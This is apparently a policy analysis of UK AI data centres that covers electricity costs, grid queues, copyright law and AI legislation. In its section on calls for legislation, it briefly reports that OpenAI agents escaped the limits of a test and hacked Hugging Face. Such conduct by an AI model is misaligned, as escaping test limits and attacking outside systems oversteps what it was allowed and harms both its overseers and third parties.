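Electricity prices vary widely among non-household customers. The UK Government's *Quarterly Energy Prices* (2026) gives an average of £241 per MWh for all non-household customers in the first three months of 2026, and £175 for manufacturers. The manufacturers' figure excludes the Climate Change Levy, a tax on business energy. According to Nesta, an innovation charity, the largest manufacturers paid only about £120 in 2025, while small ones paid more than £250. Large firms can bargain harder and shift their use to cheaper hours, and some get government support. EUROMETAL's *UK steel industry faces higher power costs than European rivals* (2026) reports a forecast by the steelmakers' trade body that they will pay £91 in 2026/27.

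A site with 8,000 GPUs would use as much electricity as a very large factory, so it would probably pay closer to £120 than £241. It might still pay more than £120, because part of the large manufacturers' price advantage comes from support that data centres may not receive.

International comparisons usually use data from the International Energy Agency (IEA), a group of mostly rich countries. Britain had the highest industrial electricity price of the 25 members that reported one for 2024, according to the UK Government's *Quarterly Energy Prices* (2025). The median was £158. Turver calculates in *UK Industrial Electricity Prices Still Highest* that the British price was about £257, 63% above the median.

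The United States did not report a price, so the common claim that British industry pays four times as much as American industry depends on other data. Deloitte's *Why Britain pays more for electricity* gives that ratio for 2023. *Renegotiating British energy policy* (McWilliams and McWilliams, 2026), a report for the think tank Civitas, gives the same ratio and puts British prices at double French prices and 70% to 75% above German prices. The table applies the Civitas report's ratios to the £257.

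| Country | Industrial price in 2024, per MWh | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| UK | £257 | Official median and Turver's percentage |
| Germany | About £150 | Civitas ratio |
| France | About £130 | Civitas ratio |
| Finland | At least £74 | Canada had the lowest reported price, £74 |
| United States | About £64 | Civitas ratio |

The Next Web wrote in April that British prices were also more than four times those in Finland and Sweden. This cannot be right for 2024, when British prices were about three and a half times those in Canada, the cheapest country in the official table. But Finland did have the lowest business prices among Britain and 14 western EU members in the second half of 2025, and Britain had the highest. France was fourth cheapest and Germany fourth most expensive.

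That ranking covers medium-sized customers, which use up to about 20,000 MWh a year, far less than an AI data centre. But Full Fact's *Does the UK have the ‘most expensive’ electricity in the world?* (2025) found that in 2024 Britain was also the most expensive country in the European comparison for very large industrial users. The gap is much narrower for steelmakers, who expect to pay £30 more than their French competitors in 2026/27 and £12 more than their German ones.

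### Why British electricity is expensive

The largest part of most bills is the wholesale cost, which is what suppliers pay generators. *Energy*, a minister's written answer about French and German prices (McDonald, 2025), explains that the most expensive power station needed to meet demand sets the wholesale price for all of them. In Britain, that is usually a gas-fired power station. For example, the country might need 30GW one evening, of which wind and nuclear can supply 20GW cheaply. If the price for the other 10GW, from gas-fired stations, is £90 per MWh, the market price for the wind and nuclear power is also £90.

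The other costs are the networks that carry the electricity, the supplier's operations, and levies that pay for government policies. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) attributes 44% of the October 2026 cap on combined household gas and electricity bills to wholesale costs, 24% to networks, 17% to operating costs and 7% to policy.

Policy levies matter more to a business that buys mainly electricity. The levies for the Renewables Obligation and Feed-in Tariffs fund older renewable projects, and the Capacity Market levy pays power stations to be available when demand is high. A government scheme will exempt some manufacturers from these levies. The exemption is worth up to £40 per MWh, according to S&P Global, or nearly a quarter of what the average manufacturer pays for electricity.

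People disagree about how much gas is to blame for high electricity prices. Carbon Brief attributes more than 80% of the rise in household bills since 2020 to wholesale costs driven by expensive gas. Turver, a critic of British energy policy, replies that British industry pays less for gas than the IEA median, so gas cannot explain why its electricity is the most expensive.

Both have a point, because Carbon Brief explains why bills rose, while Turver explains why they are higher than in other countries. Gas can still contribute to the international gap if it sets the price more often in Britain than in France, which has nuclear power, or the Nordic countries, which have hydropower. But it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A gas power station turns roughly half the energy in its fuel into electricity, so at the £37 per MWh that manufacturers paid for gas in early 2026, the fuel for one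 MWh of electricity would cost about £75. That is less than half of the £175 they paid for the electricity.

Prices have probably risen since then. The war in Iran pushed up the price of gas during 2026, which raises businesses' bills gradually as their fixed contracts run out.

### What the difference costs an AI data centre

OpenAI gave the cost of energy as a reason for pausing Stargate UK. If each GPU needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling (close to the 2.2 kilowatts planned at Loughton), the first 8,000 GPUs would draw 16MW and use about 140,000 MWh a year at full load. The full 31,000 would draw 62MW and use about 543,000 MWh a year.

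Each extra £50 per MWh would therefore add about £7m a year to the cost of the first phase, or £27m a year for the full project. At the government's price for an H100, the chips would cost £288m for the first phase and £1.1bn for the full project.

| Price difference per MWh | Example | Extra cost a year, 8,000 GPUs | Extra cost a year, 31,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| £30 | British and French steelmakers, 2026/27 | £4m | £16m |
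| £50 | Round figure | £7m | £27m |
| £193 | British and American industry, 2024 | £27m | £105m |

If the chips last five years, a £50 difference in the electricity price adds a cost equal to 12% of the chips' price. A company with a good reason to be in Britain could probably accept that. A £193 difference adds nearly half the chips' price, and most companies would put the chips elsewhere. The proportions are the same for both phases, so building the larger version would not have reduced the problem.

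The £50 row is probably more realistic. Britain's largest manufacturers paid £120 and the American average was about £64, a gap of £56, though large American users probably also pay less than their country's average. The example also overstates the importance of electricity. Its 2-kilowatt figure comes from Nvidia's newer chips, which cost more than an H100, and it leaves out the buildings and other equipment. Few data centres run at full load all year.

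OpenAI's complaint is therefore believable, but electricity is unlikely to have stopped the project by itself unless Nscale faced a price close to the British average. Neither company has published the price on offer. OpenAI had reason to worry about running costs, because it had never made a profit, and IET reported that only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it. But Stargate UK was meant for banks and public bodies that needed to keep their data in Britain, and they might have paid extra to do so.

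### The discount for AI Growth Zones

In November 2025 the UK government promised cheaper electricity to data centres in some of its AI Growth Zones from April 2027. It set the maximum discount for a 500MW site at £24 per MWh in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. The start date depends on Parliament passing the legislation in time, and officials still had to consult on the details.

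The amounts vary because of bottlenecks in the grid. On a windy day, Scottish wind farms can produce more electricity than the power lines to England can carry. The system operator then pays some of them to switch off and pays power stations further south, usually gas ones, to generate the replacement power. These payments are called constraint costs, and all customers share them. A data centre in Lanarkshire can use the surplus locally, so the operator pays less. The government wants to pass that saving on to the data centre by exempting it from some charges on its bill.

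Only two of the five existing zones, Lanarkshire and the North East, stand to benefit from the electricity discount. Culham and the two Welsh zones get no discount. There is also a discount for Cumbria, but Cumbria has no zone.

The UK government said its measures could save a 500MW data centre up to £80m a year. At a discount of £24 per MWh, the site would have to average about three-quarters of its full power over the year to save that much. For Stargate UK at Cobalt Park, the North East discount would be worth at most £2m a year with 8,000 GPUs and £7.6m with 31,000. The discount would cover more than a quarter of a £50 price gap, but only 7% of the gap between average British and American prices. Ministers will review the scheme in 2030, so a data centre that opened in 2028 could count on the discount for only two years.

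Ministers promised "no additional cost for other electricity billpayers", but Briefly's *Brits to foot power bill for datacenters under UK AI plans* pointed out that if the government covered the discounts, ordinary people would pay for them through their taxes. DSIT declined to give an official statement.

The promise is reasonable if the discount attracts a data centre that would otherwise have gone to London or abroad, and if the site cuts constraint costs. The case is weaker for a company that would have built in Scotland anyway, such as DataVita, which has been in Lanarkshire since 2016. The discount may let DataVita keep the saving from its expansion, which would otherwise have reduced everyone's bills a little. A data centre also runs on calm days, when Scotland has no surplus wind power and the site adds to demand. The discount should therefore reflect the savings a site makes over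 the whole year, which will be hard to measure.

### Other help with electricity bills

The British Industrial Competitiveness Scheme will cut electricity bills by up to 25% for more than 10,000 manufacturers from April 2027, according to the UK Government's *Government cuts electricity bill for 10,000 manufacturers in boost for UK competitiveness*. They will also get a one-off payment for the support they would have received had the scheme started in April 2026.

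Data centres do not appear to qualify, because the scheme is for manufacturing industries such as cars, aerospace and chemicals. A car parts factory next to Cobalt Park could save up to £40 per MWh, while a data centre in the zone would save at most £14. At the manufacturers' rate, 8,000 GPUs would cost about £5.6m a year less to run. Ministers may have good reasons for preferring factories, which employ far more people for the electricity they use. But ministers are lifting these levies from manufacturers to make British industry more competitive, so they can hardly argue that the levies do no harm to data centres.

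Burnham's own cut in electricity bills is for households, whose VAT on electricity he reduced from 5% to zero from 1 October 2026. This saves the average household about £50 a year, based on an official estimate of £1,077 for its annual electricity bill. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reported that the money would come partly from abandoning Starmer's digital ID scheme, although a former minister said that nobody had ever worked out its cost.

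IFS's *Response to the announcement of a temporary cut to VAT* criticised the cut as badly targeted, because richer households gain the most in cash terms and electricity prices had changed little since the war began. The cut does nothing for data centres, since most businesses can reclaim VAT. Data centres also gained nothing from an earlier change in April 2026, when the government moved some policy costs from electricity bills to general taxation. UKERC's *The cost of electricity in the UK* put the saving from that change at about £100 per household.

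### How a site gets a grid connection

Britain has a high-voltage transmission network, which carries electricity over long distances, and local distribution networks, which take it to most customers. A developer who wants to connect a large data centre goes through roughly these steps:

1. **Application:** The developer asks for a certain amount of power at a certain place. A medium-sized site applies to the local network company, such as UK Power Networks in Essex. The largest apply to the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that runs the electricity system.
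2. **Study:** Engineers work out whether the cables and substations can carry the extra load, assuming that everyone ahead in the queue also connects.
3. **Offer:** The network gives the developer a price, a connection date and a list of the work needed.
4. **Acceptance:** The developer signs the offer and takes a place in the queue. It usually has to provide some financial security as the work goes on.
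5. **Construction:** The network company builds or enlarges its substations and lines. The developer builds the data centre.
6. **Connection:** Engineers test the link and switch it on.

The second and fifth steps cause most of the delay. A 50MW data centre may need only a short cable to the nearest substation, but if that substation is full, the network operator has to enlarge it first. The high-voltage line feeding the substation may be full as well. The Next Web put the wait for a connection at three to eight years and building time at 18 to 24 months. A very large site takes three years to build, which is about as long as the shortest wait for a connection.

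### Why the queue is so long

By June 2025 the queue had reached 125GW of demand, according to a consultation that the regulator, Ofgem, published on 29 July 2026. Anthony at GridteamAI (2026) reports in *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* that data centres accounted for about 73GW of this, in some 315 projects, and that only about 2GW of data centres had a connection. Forty projects had each asked for 500MW or more, and together they made up 43% of the data centre total.

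Most of these data centres will never be built. The 73GW is about twice the country's average electricity demand, and 12 times the AI capacity that DSIT thought Britain would need by 2030.

The queue grew partly because AI companies want more power, but also because the rules encouraged developers to ask for too much. Networks traditionally offered places in order of application, and holding a place cost little compared with the value of a site with power. A developer unsure where to build could apply in five places and keep the best offer, and a landowner could apply without any customer, hoping to sell the site later.

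These speculative projects delay the real ones. If a network operator expects 500MW of new demand on a line that can carry 200MW, it tells later applicants to wait for a bigger line, even if most of the 500MW never appears. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a delay comes from a physical shortage of capacity and how much from speculative projects.

### What the reforms change

In April 2025, Ofgem approved the first large reform, NESO's plan to reorganise the queue (CMS, *Once shaken, now stirred*, 2025). NESO began to favour projects that were ready to build and that the country needed over those that had applied first. The test of need worked best for power stations and batteries, because the government had published targets for how much of each it wanted. There was no similar way to choose between data centres, whose part of the queue was growing rapidly.

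Ministers turned to data centres that November. They called slow connections the "single biggest blocker" for the growth zones and proposed four changes:

- **Reallocation:** When a project leaves the queue, a growth zone or another project of strategic importance gets first call on its capacity.
- **Reservation:** The network can hold capacity at a particular place for a project of this kind.
- **Self-build:** A developer can construct its own high-voltage lines and substations if that would be quicker than waiting for the network company. It could then keep them or hand them over.
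- **Engineering help:** Every data centre project in a growth zone can use the Connections Accelerator Service, a team that looks for ways around delays.

If a speculative 300MW project near Blyth gave up its place, the new rules would allow its capacity to go to a data centre in the North East zone with a customer and planning permission. Previously, it might have gone to another speculative project.

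The government said its measures could bring power to a site up to five years sooner, which is a best case. Reallocating capacity helps only if someone gives it up in the right place, and moving one project forward can delay another. Letting developers build their own connections helps when only the last few miles of cable are missing, but a developer can't rebuild the network for a whole region.

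Nscale's Loughton project is outside the zones, so it could get priority for a grid connection only if ministers decided that it was strategically important in its own right. Even then, a higher place in the queue would help little if the network had no spare capacity.

In July 2026 Ofgem consulted on charging data centres a fee to deter speculative projects. The fee was still only a proposal in late November. It could work well if it is large enough, because a developer with a signed customer would pay it to get power years earlier, while one who had applied in five places would have a reason to give up four of them. Speculators would treat a low fee as a small cost of doing business, but a fee set too high could drive out young companies with good projects and leave the queue to the American technology giants.

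### Generating electricity on site

Some developers would rather not wait for a grid connection. Fuse, an energy company, is moving into AI infrastructure because it thinks controlling its own electricity supply will let it build data centres faster, according to Koopman's *Fuse takes on UK AI power crisis* (2026). Drax's plan to supply a data centre directly from its power station and Nscale's interest in fuel cells at Loughton are based on the same idea.

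On-site generation can help with price as well as access, because electricity that never enters the public network avoids some network charges and levies. But most of the quick options burn or convert gas. At early 2026 prices, the fuel alone would cost around £75 per MWh. If gas prices rose by half, running a 16MW site would cost about £5m more a year, which is most of the extra cost of a £50 per MWh gap in electricity prices. The site would also produce carbon dioxide, and its operator would probably still want a grid connection as a backup.

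### Whether households will pay

The main objection to connecting so many data centres is that other customers may pay for them. Huxiu's *AI数据中心电力成本正转嫁家庭* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article from the London School of Economics, describes three ways this could happen. Everyone may share the cost of substations and lines built mainly for data centres. Higher demand can make expensive power stations run more often, which raises the wholesale price for everyone. Old, polluting power stations may also have to stay open longer if the grid is overloaded.

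The article's example is PJM, the largest American grid, where the wholesale price rose from about $78 to $137 per MWh in a year. Data centres may not have caused all of that increase. In October, Hale (2026) reported a similar warning for Europe in *Data center boom across Europe could well lead to higher electricity prices*.

Data centres are not a major cause of Britain's high electricity bills today. Only about 2GW is connected, and most of the rise in bills since 2020 came from wholesale costs, according to Carbon Brief's figures. New data centres could reduce bills in some places. The cost of running a network is largely fixed, so a big customer that uses spare capacity can lower the charge for everyone else. The government also expects sites in Scotland and the north to cut constraint costs.

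The danger is greater where the network has to expand. If a company builds a new substation for a 500MW data centre that never opens, its other customers will probably have to cover any cost the developer has not paid. The size of the queue makes this a real possibility. The article's remedy is a special tariff for very large users, which would make data centres pay directly for the grid upgrades and backup power they need. The voluntary Data Centre Covenant does not require this.

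The discount for data centres is also a political problem for ministers, because it is due to start three months after household energy bills rise. The cap on those bills will go up by 26% in January 2027, which will take British bills to 70% above the EU average, according to Euronews' *UK households' energy bills to rise to 70% above EU average* (2026).

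## Copyright rules and the proposed AI bill

OpenAI blamed both energy costs and regulation when it paused Stargate UK, but did not name a specific rule. Most British arguments about AI regulation concern either copyright, which limits the material developers can use for training, or the lack of a general AI law, which some politicians think leaves investors uncertain. By early December 2026 the government had dropped its plan to relax copyright and had not chosen a replacement, and Reynolds had just rejected a law on the most advanced models.

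### What the law says about copying for AI

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not the facts or ideas in it. A journalist can report the facts in a rival newspaper's article but can't copy the article. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, anyone who copies a protected work in the UK needs the owner's permission, usually a licence, unless an exception applies. Training an AI model involves copying, because the developer normally downloads the works and converts them into a suitable format before training. The most advanced models need billions of texts or images.

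The law has two exceptions that might help a developer. One allows certain temporary copies. The other allows text and data mining, which means using software to find patterns in large collections of material, but only for non-commercial research. A university team could rely on the second exception to analyse journal articles, while a start-up building a product from the same articles would need licences. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places Britain "among the countries with greater protections for right holders".

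British courts have hardly tested these rules on AI. Getty Images, a picture agency, accused Stability AI of copying its photographs to train an image generator, but dropped that claim because it had no evidence that the training had happened in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court rejected a further claim that the finished model was an illegal copy, because the model did not store the pictures. Gregor Schmid, a lawyer at Taylor Wessing, said in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) that he knew of no leading case on training with copyrighted material. Getty appealed, but Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* warned that the Court of Appeal would not settle every UK copyright question about AI.

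The main limit of British copyright law, as Getty's difficulty shows, is that it covers only copying done in Britain. An American company can copy a British novelist's books in California, under American law, and sell the resulting model to customers in London.

### The exception and its opponents

On 17 December 2024 Starmer's government opened a consultation with four options:

| Option | Effect on AI developers |
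|---|---|
| 0. No change | They need a licence for most commercial training in the UK |
| 1. Stronger copyright | They need a licence in all cases |
| 2. Broad exception | They can train on copyrighted works without permission |
| 3. Exception with an opt-out | They can train on a work unless its owner objects, and must be more open about their sources |

Ministers preferred option 3, which resembled the European Union's rules. It would have moved the burden from the developer to the artist. Any AI company could have trained on a novelist's books for free unless she opted out.

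Many artists thought an opt-out would be impractical. An illustrator can put a notice on her own website, but not on the other sites where shops and fans have posted her pictures. Artists also objected to giving away work that would help AI companies compete with them. Some copyright owners, including Getty and several news publishers, already sell licences for training and would find fewer buyers if developers could take most material for free.

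AI developers replied that an exception would support innovation in Britain. Google argued that its models store "learned relationships" instead of the works themselves. The Publishers Association pointed to evidence that a model had reproduced text from a Harry Potter novel word for word. Both claims can be accurate, since a model mostly learns general patterns but can memorise a passage that appears many times in its training data.

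Option 3, which had angered the creative industries, was meant to attract AI companies and researchers. Some of them also disliked it, because it was stricter than the rules in other countries and so would not make Britain competitive for training.

### The government's change of position

The creative industries organised a large campaign, with Elton John and Dua Lipa as its best-known supporters. *Dame Caroline Dinenage MP* (2026), an interview published by the authors' licensing society ALCS, also names Paul McCartney among the critics. The consultation closed on 25 February 2025 with 11,520 responses, most of which rejected the government's preferred option. Many responses repeated template letters, so the total is better evidence of how well the campaigners had organised than of public opinion.

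Parliament was then debating the Data (Use and Access) Bill, and campaigners' allies tried to use it to make AI companies disclose what they had copied. As a compromise, the 2025 Act required ministers to publish a report on copyright and AI and an economic assessment, but did not change the law on AI training.

Ministers published both on 18 March 2026, nearly 13 months after the consultation closed. A week earlier, a House of Lords committee had recommended a licensing-based system with compulsory disclosure and no exception for commercial AI training, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*.

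In the report, the UK government wrote that an exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". Ministers did not adopt another option. They said there was no consensus and too little evidence, and that they would not change copyright law until they were confident a reform would work. The blog post *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* concluded that the government had "essentially binned all of its options", while Osborne Clarke (2026) advised that all options remained on the table. The two readings largely agree, because ministers had neither chosen an option nor permanently ruled any out.

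The report left the law unchanged and contained no new ban, although Computer Weekly, which dated the result to late March, described it as a holding position that "barred open access" to copyrighted works for training. Developers lost only the prospect of a more favourable law, 22 days before OpenAI paused Stargate UK.

Most of the other decisions were promises of further work:

| Subject | Position in March 2026 | Position by autumn 2026 |
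|---|---|---|
| Exception for AI training | Gather more evidence and consider other approaches | No change unless ministers are confident it is workable |
| Disclosure of training material | Develop best practice with industry | Under review, with a legal duty still possible |
| Labels on AI-made content | Work with industry on best practice | Interim report due in the autumn |
| Licensing | Leave it to the market and monitor progress | Still monitoring |
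| Digital replicas (AI copies of a person's face or voice) | Consult in summer 2026 | MPs still waiting for the consultation on 13 October |

The clearest new proposal from ministers was to end copyright protection for works created by a computer with no human author. Britain has protected these works since 1988, and the change would not be immediate.

The lack of evidence was a fair reason to be cautious, but waiting also has a drawback, as the Society of Authors had pointed out during the consultation. A developer is less likely to pay for a licence if the government might soon make the same material free, so legal uncertainty can hold back the licensing market that ministers said they wanted to grow.

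### Whether copyright can explain a stalled data centre

How much copyright matters to a data centre depends on the work its computers do.

| Activity | Where it usually happens | Position under UK copyright law |
|---|---|---|
| Training a large model | Abroad, mostly in the United States | Needs licences if the copying is done in the UK |
| Fine-tuning (adapting an existing model to a particular task) | Often in the UK, for British firms | Needs licences for new copyrighted material |
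| Searching documents to answer a question | Varies | Needs licences for many outside documents copied in the UK |
| Running a finished model | Varies | Usually needs no new licence, but the owner of a work can sue if the model stores or reproduces it |

A copyright exception for AI training would have done little for Stargate UK, which was mainly meant for deploying models. Computer Weekly reported that Nscale had described it as a platform for deploying OpenAI's technology. Large AI companies also told the government that they trained their main models abroad.

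Copyright could have made OpenAI reluctant to run its models in Britain, because using a model at Cobalt Park would have meant putting a copy of it on computers there. In the Getty case, the High Court accepted that a model trained abroad could in principle be an illegal copy if it contained protected works. A Munich court has found that song lyrics produced by an OpenAI model were evidence that the model had memorised them. OpenAI could reduce this risk in Britain by keeping its models on foreign computers and serving British customers from there.

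But this is a weak explanation for the pause. Getty lost in the High Court two months after the companies announced Stargate UK, so the legal risk had probably fallen by April 2026, even with an appeal to come.

Copyright is a more plausible obstacle to a data centre built for training. A developer choosing whether to train a new model in Northumberland or Texas would have to consider whether it could use the same data in both places. Officials accepted that copyright influences such choices, along with computing resources, energy costs and other regulation, but said it was uncertain how far a reform would bring significant investment in AI development to Britain. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economic assessment published with the report, offers only an "illustration" of the likely costs and benefits.

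Current copyright law probably does more harm to small British companies than to OpenAI. Many start-ups fine-tune foreign models, for example on British legislation and court judgments to make a tool for solicitors. They may need licences for some of that material, and few can afford to move the work abroad to avoid British law. If ministers want copyright reform to help growth, these firms are a better reason for it than Stargate UK.

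Copyright explains even less about Loughton, where the electricity network could not supply the site.

### The comparison with the rest of Europe

Lord Clement-Jones had dismissed OpenAI's complaint, saying that the rest of Europe has similar rules. He implied that if British regulation were the real problem, OpenAI would have the same reason to avoid France or Germany.

EU copyright law gives AI developers more freedom than British law does. It has one exception for text and data mining in scientific research and another for general use, including commercial use. The second lets a company mine any work it can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. For works published online, the opt-out must be readable by software. Britain considered a similar rule and then dropped it, so a French start-up can train on many web pages that a British one would need permission to use.

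In practice, the difference is smaller than it looks. Creative Commons complained in *Key Issues* (2026), its submission to a European Commission consultation in October, that the scope of the EU exceptions was uncertain and that there was no agreed standard for opting out. Without such a standard, a developer may not be able to tell whether an owner has objected. The Munich ruling also shows that a company can lose a copyright case in a country that has these exceptions.

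Clement-Jones has a stronger case about regulation in general. The EU requires developers to publish information about their training data, and Britain does not. But he compared Britain only with Europe, and OpenAI could also have put its chips in the United States. Developers there rely on "fair use", a defence that allows copying without permission in some circumstances. Whether it covers AI training is still in dispute, and more than 70 copyright cases had reportedly been brought against AI developers by March 2026, but companies have continued to train models there. Copyright could therefore make the United States more attractive than Britain for training, but it does little to explain why OpenAI would stop a project for running models.

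### The promised AI bill

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July repeated the aim, but the government did not publish a bill.

Britain instead relies on existing laws and regulators. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) lists data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety among the areas they cover. A company that used AI to reject job applicants, for example, would have to comply with employment and data protection law. But no British law specifically requires the developer of the underlying model to have it tested before release.

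Lord Holmes wanted the government to fill this gap with a "cross sector, cross economy AI Bill". He told Computer Weekly in April that ministers seemed to have no intention of including one in the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, and it appears that they did not. In September a government spokesperson said only that the existing framework might not always be sufficient. In October the lawyer John Buyers told Breese that Britain had "nothing framed specifically at frontier models".

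### Whether a bill would help investment

Holmes argued that a bill would give companies clarity and consistency, which would help data centre construction, start-ups and the development of sovereign AI. A company considering a ten-year investment may prefer a known, moderate rule to the possibility of a much stricter one later. A single law could also help a small firm whose product falls under several regulators. A firm selling software to both hospitals and banks, for instance, might have to meet one set of requirements instead of two.

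The bill could save companies money if it replaced overlapping rules, but it would cost them more if it added a new regulator to the existing ones. Legal clarity alone is also not enough to attract AI developers. British copyright law is fairly clear that commercial training usually needs a licence, and American law is much less certain, yet the large developers train mostly in America. They seem willing to accept legal uncertainty if the rules may turn out to be favourable.

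The opposing argument is that light rules attract investment because companies can release products sooner and spend less on lawyers. The United States gives this some support, but it also has cheaper electricity, more chips and the developers' headquarters. OpenAI paused Stargate UK even though the UK has no general AI law, which is evidence against relying on light rules.

An AI bill would probably make little difference to data centres. Its main duties would fall on the companies that develop or use models, while data centre owners mostly worry about power, planning permission and tenants. QTS stayed committed to Cambois and DataVita raised its £300m in Lanarkshire, and neither showed any sign of waiting for a bill. Holmes's case is stronger for start-ups that sell AI products to cautious customers such as hospitals.

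### Calls for legislation since July

By the autumn, most of the pressure for a law was about safety. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah wrote to Narayan about OpenAI agents that had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough, or whether the government was considering new legal requirements.

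More than 70 MPs and peers then asked Burnham to support the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, Stan (2026) reported on 15 September in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government said a ban was not the right approach. Narayan (2026) did not rule out other measures, promising in a letter to Liam Byrne on 23 September to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

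The government chose to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in Parliament. On 12 October, Narayan told MPs that ministers were considering how to use the bill to deal with AI attacks and loss of control over AI systems (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). A week later, the government tabled an amendment to help it learn from AI-related cyber incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. More detailed regulations and a consultation with industry are to follow.

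The amendment may reach further than this suggests. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that what appears to be the same clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Smith criticises the measure, and its effect will depend heavily on later regulations. But if this description is accurate, a law mainly about cyber security could give ministers some of the powers that people want from an AI bill.

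In a BBC interview on 6 December, Reynolds ruled out going much further. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law. He also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that Reynolds mainly worried that companies might respond by withholding their most advanced models from Britain. Byrne disagreed, saying Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in the country.

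Byrne has a point, because companies have a commercial reason to accept reasonable rules in a large market. The danger is greater for AISI, which often sees models before their release. Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials feared a new regulator could cause the institute to lose this early access. A developer could stop sharing unreleased models with AISI and still sell the finished ones to British customers. Narayan had told MPs in October that the government had spent several weeks working with the laboratories and the American government to keep the access, so ministers evidently did not take it for granted.

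### Who is responsible

Narayan leads on AI policy from the Cabinet Office, but the lead minister for copyright is harder to identify. On 27 August, Reynolds's department, DBIST, answered Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which more than 10,000 people had signed to demand that AI companies disclose the works they train on. That suggests DBIST leads on copyright. But *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026), a September staff chart from Nandy's department, DCMS, lists a team for "Creative Industries and AI".

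On 13 October, Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries. In the letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked which minister was now responsible and when the overdue consultation on digital replicas would begin. She wanted an answer by 30 October, but the government does not appear to have published one by early December.

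## The charge that UK technology policy is inconsistent

Critics say British technology policy changes too often for companies to rely on it. Starmer offered AI developers political stability in January 2025. Within 18 months his government had dropped its copyright plan, and his successor had scrapped his digital identity scheme and announced the end of DSIT.

### What the critics mean

People who call the policy inconsistent have several complaints. One is that ministers announce policies and then drop them. When Starmer weakened his digital identity scheme in January 2026, the Liberal Democrat MP Lisa Smart joked that Number 10 must be buying motion sickness tablets in bulk to cope with its U-turns, according to Sky News' *Government U-turns on mandatory digital ID cards for workers* (2026).

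Others object to constant reorganisation. Tom Glason, who runs ScaleWise, told Raconteur that growing companies needed the government "to stop moving the goalposts". Clifford, who had welcomed Narayan's promotion, called closing DSIT "a big mistake". Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. There was also much upheaval before Burnham. Computer Weekly's *Digital downgrade* noted that five of the eight DSIT managers with digital responsibilities were at one point temporary.

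When OpenAI paused Stargate UK, Ben Spencer, the Conservative shadow science minister, accused Labour of "courting big tech headlines" while neglecting start-ups and the basic conditions that attract investment, according to The National's *OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs*.

Only the reversals are strictly inconsistent. The government still wanted Stargate UK and Loughton when OpenAI and Microsoft stepped back. Ministers had announced projects they did not control, and the remedy is to check projects before announcing them. A reorganisation can also leave policy unchanged, although it takes time and money. The Institute for Government puts the upfront cost of a new department at £15m or more. Raconteur cites industry estimates that the break-up could take six months. Kendall said in January that Britain had two years to secure a place in AI, so the break-up could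 take up a quarter of that time. The industry had lobbied against the change, so its estimate may be too high.

### The Edinburgh supercomputer

In October 2023 Sunak's government chose the University of Edinburgh to host Britain's first exascale computer, a machine that can do a billion billion calculations a second. (The "AI exaFLOPS" in DSIT's later targets count calculations done at lower precision, so the figures are not comparable.) Ministers promised £800m for the machine and another £500m for computers for AI research.

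Labour withdrew the whole £1.3bn on 2 August 2024, four weeks after taking office. The university had already spent £31m on a new wing for the machine, according to DCD's *University of Edinburgh's vice-chancellor lobbies politicians to restore exascale supercomputer funding*.

The government said it could not afford the project. Rachel Reeves, then the chancellor, had just accused the Conservatives of leaving a £22bn hole in the public finances, as Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation science's HS2 moment* reported. DSIT said the previous government had promised the money without putting it in a budget, which Conservatives repeatedly disputed, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with £750m funding pledge* (2025). Unnamed government sources also told the Financial Times that the project made "little strategic sense",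 as DIGIT later recalled. Unlike a lack of funding, that reason would still count against the project once money was available.

Ten months later, on 11 June 2025, Reeves promised up to £750m for a national supercomputer at the same university. She told Scottish Business News (*Chancellor confirms £750 million for Edinburgh supercomputer after funding U-turn*) that investment in science would help to "kickstart economic growth", a reason that applied equally when the project was dropped the previous August.

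| | 2023 plan | 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Money promised | £800m | Up to £750m, including £300m to £330m for the computer itself |
| Speed | Exascale | At least a billion billion calculations a second |
| Expected start | 2025 | First quarter of 2028 |

Labour cancelled an exascale computer in Edinburgh and then ordered another for almost the same price. The £500m cut to AI research computing did not last either, since DSIT's roadmap of July 2025 included more than £1bn for the AI Research Resource.

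The new machine should start work two to three years after the original date. The cancellation accounts for ten months of the delay, and planning a new project took up much of the rest. But the first machine might also have been late, and the second is already behind schedule. UKRI, the public research funder that will own the computer, had planned to invite bids in February 2026 and start the contract that September. The bidding process began at the end of July, and EPCC (2026), the university's supercomputing centre, expects a winner in early 2027.

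The wait is most serious for researchers who use ARCHER2, the existing national supercomputer in Edinburgh. UKRI decided to close it in November 2026, more than 12 months before its replacement arrives. Mark Parsons, EPCC's director, called the decision inexplicable. There would have been no gap if the first exascale machine had opened close to its original date.

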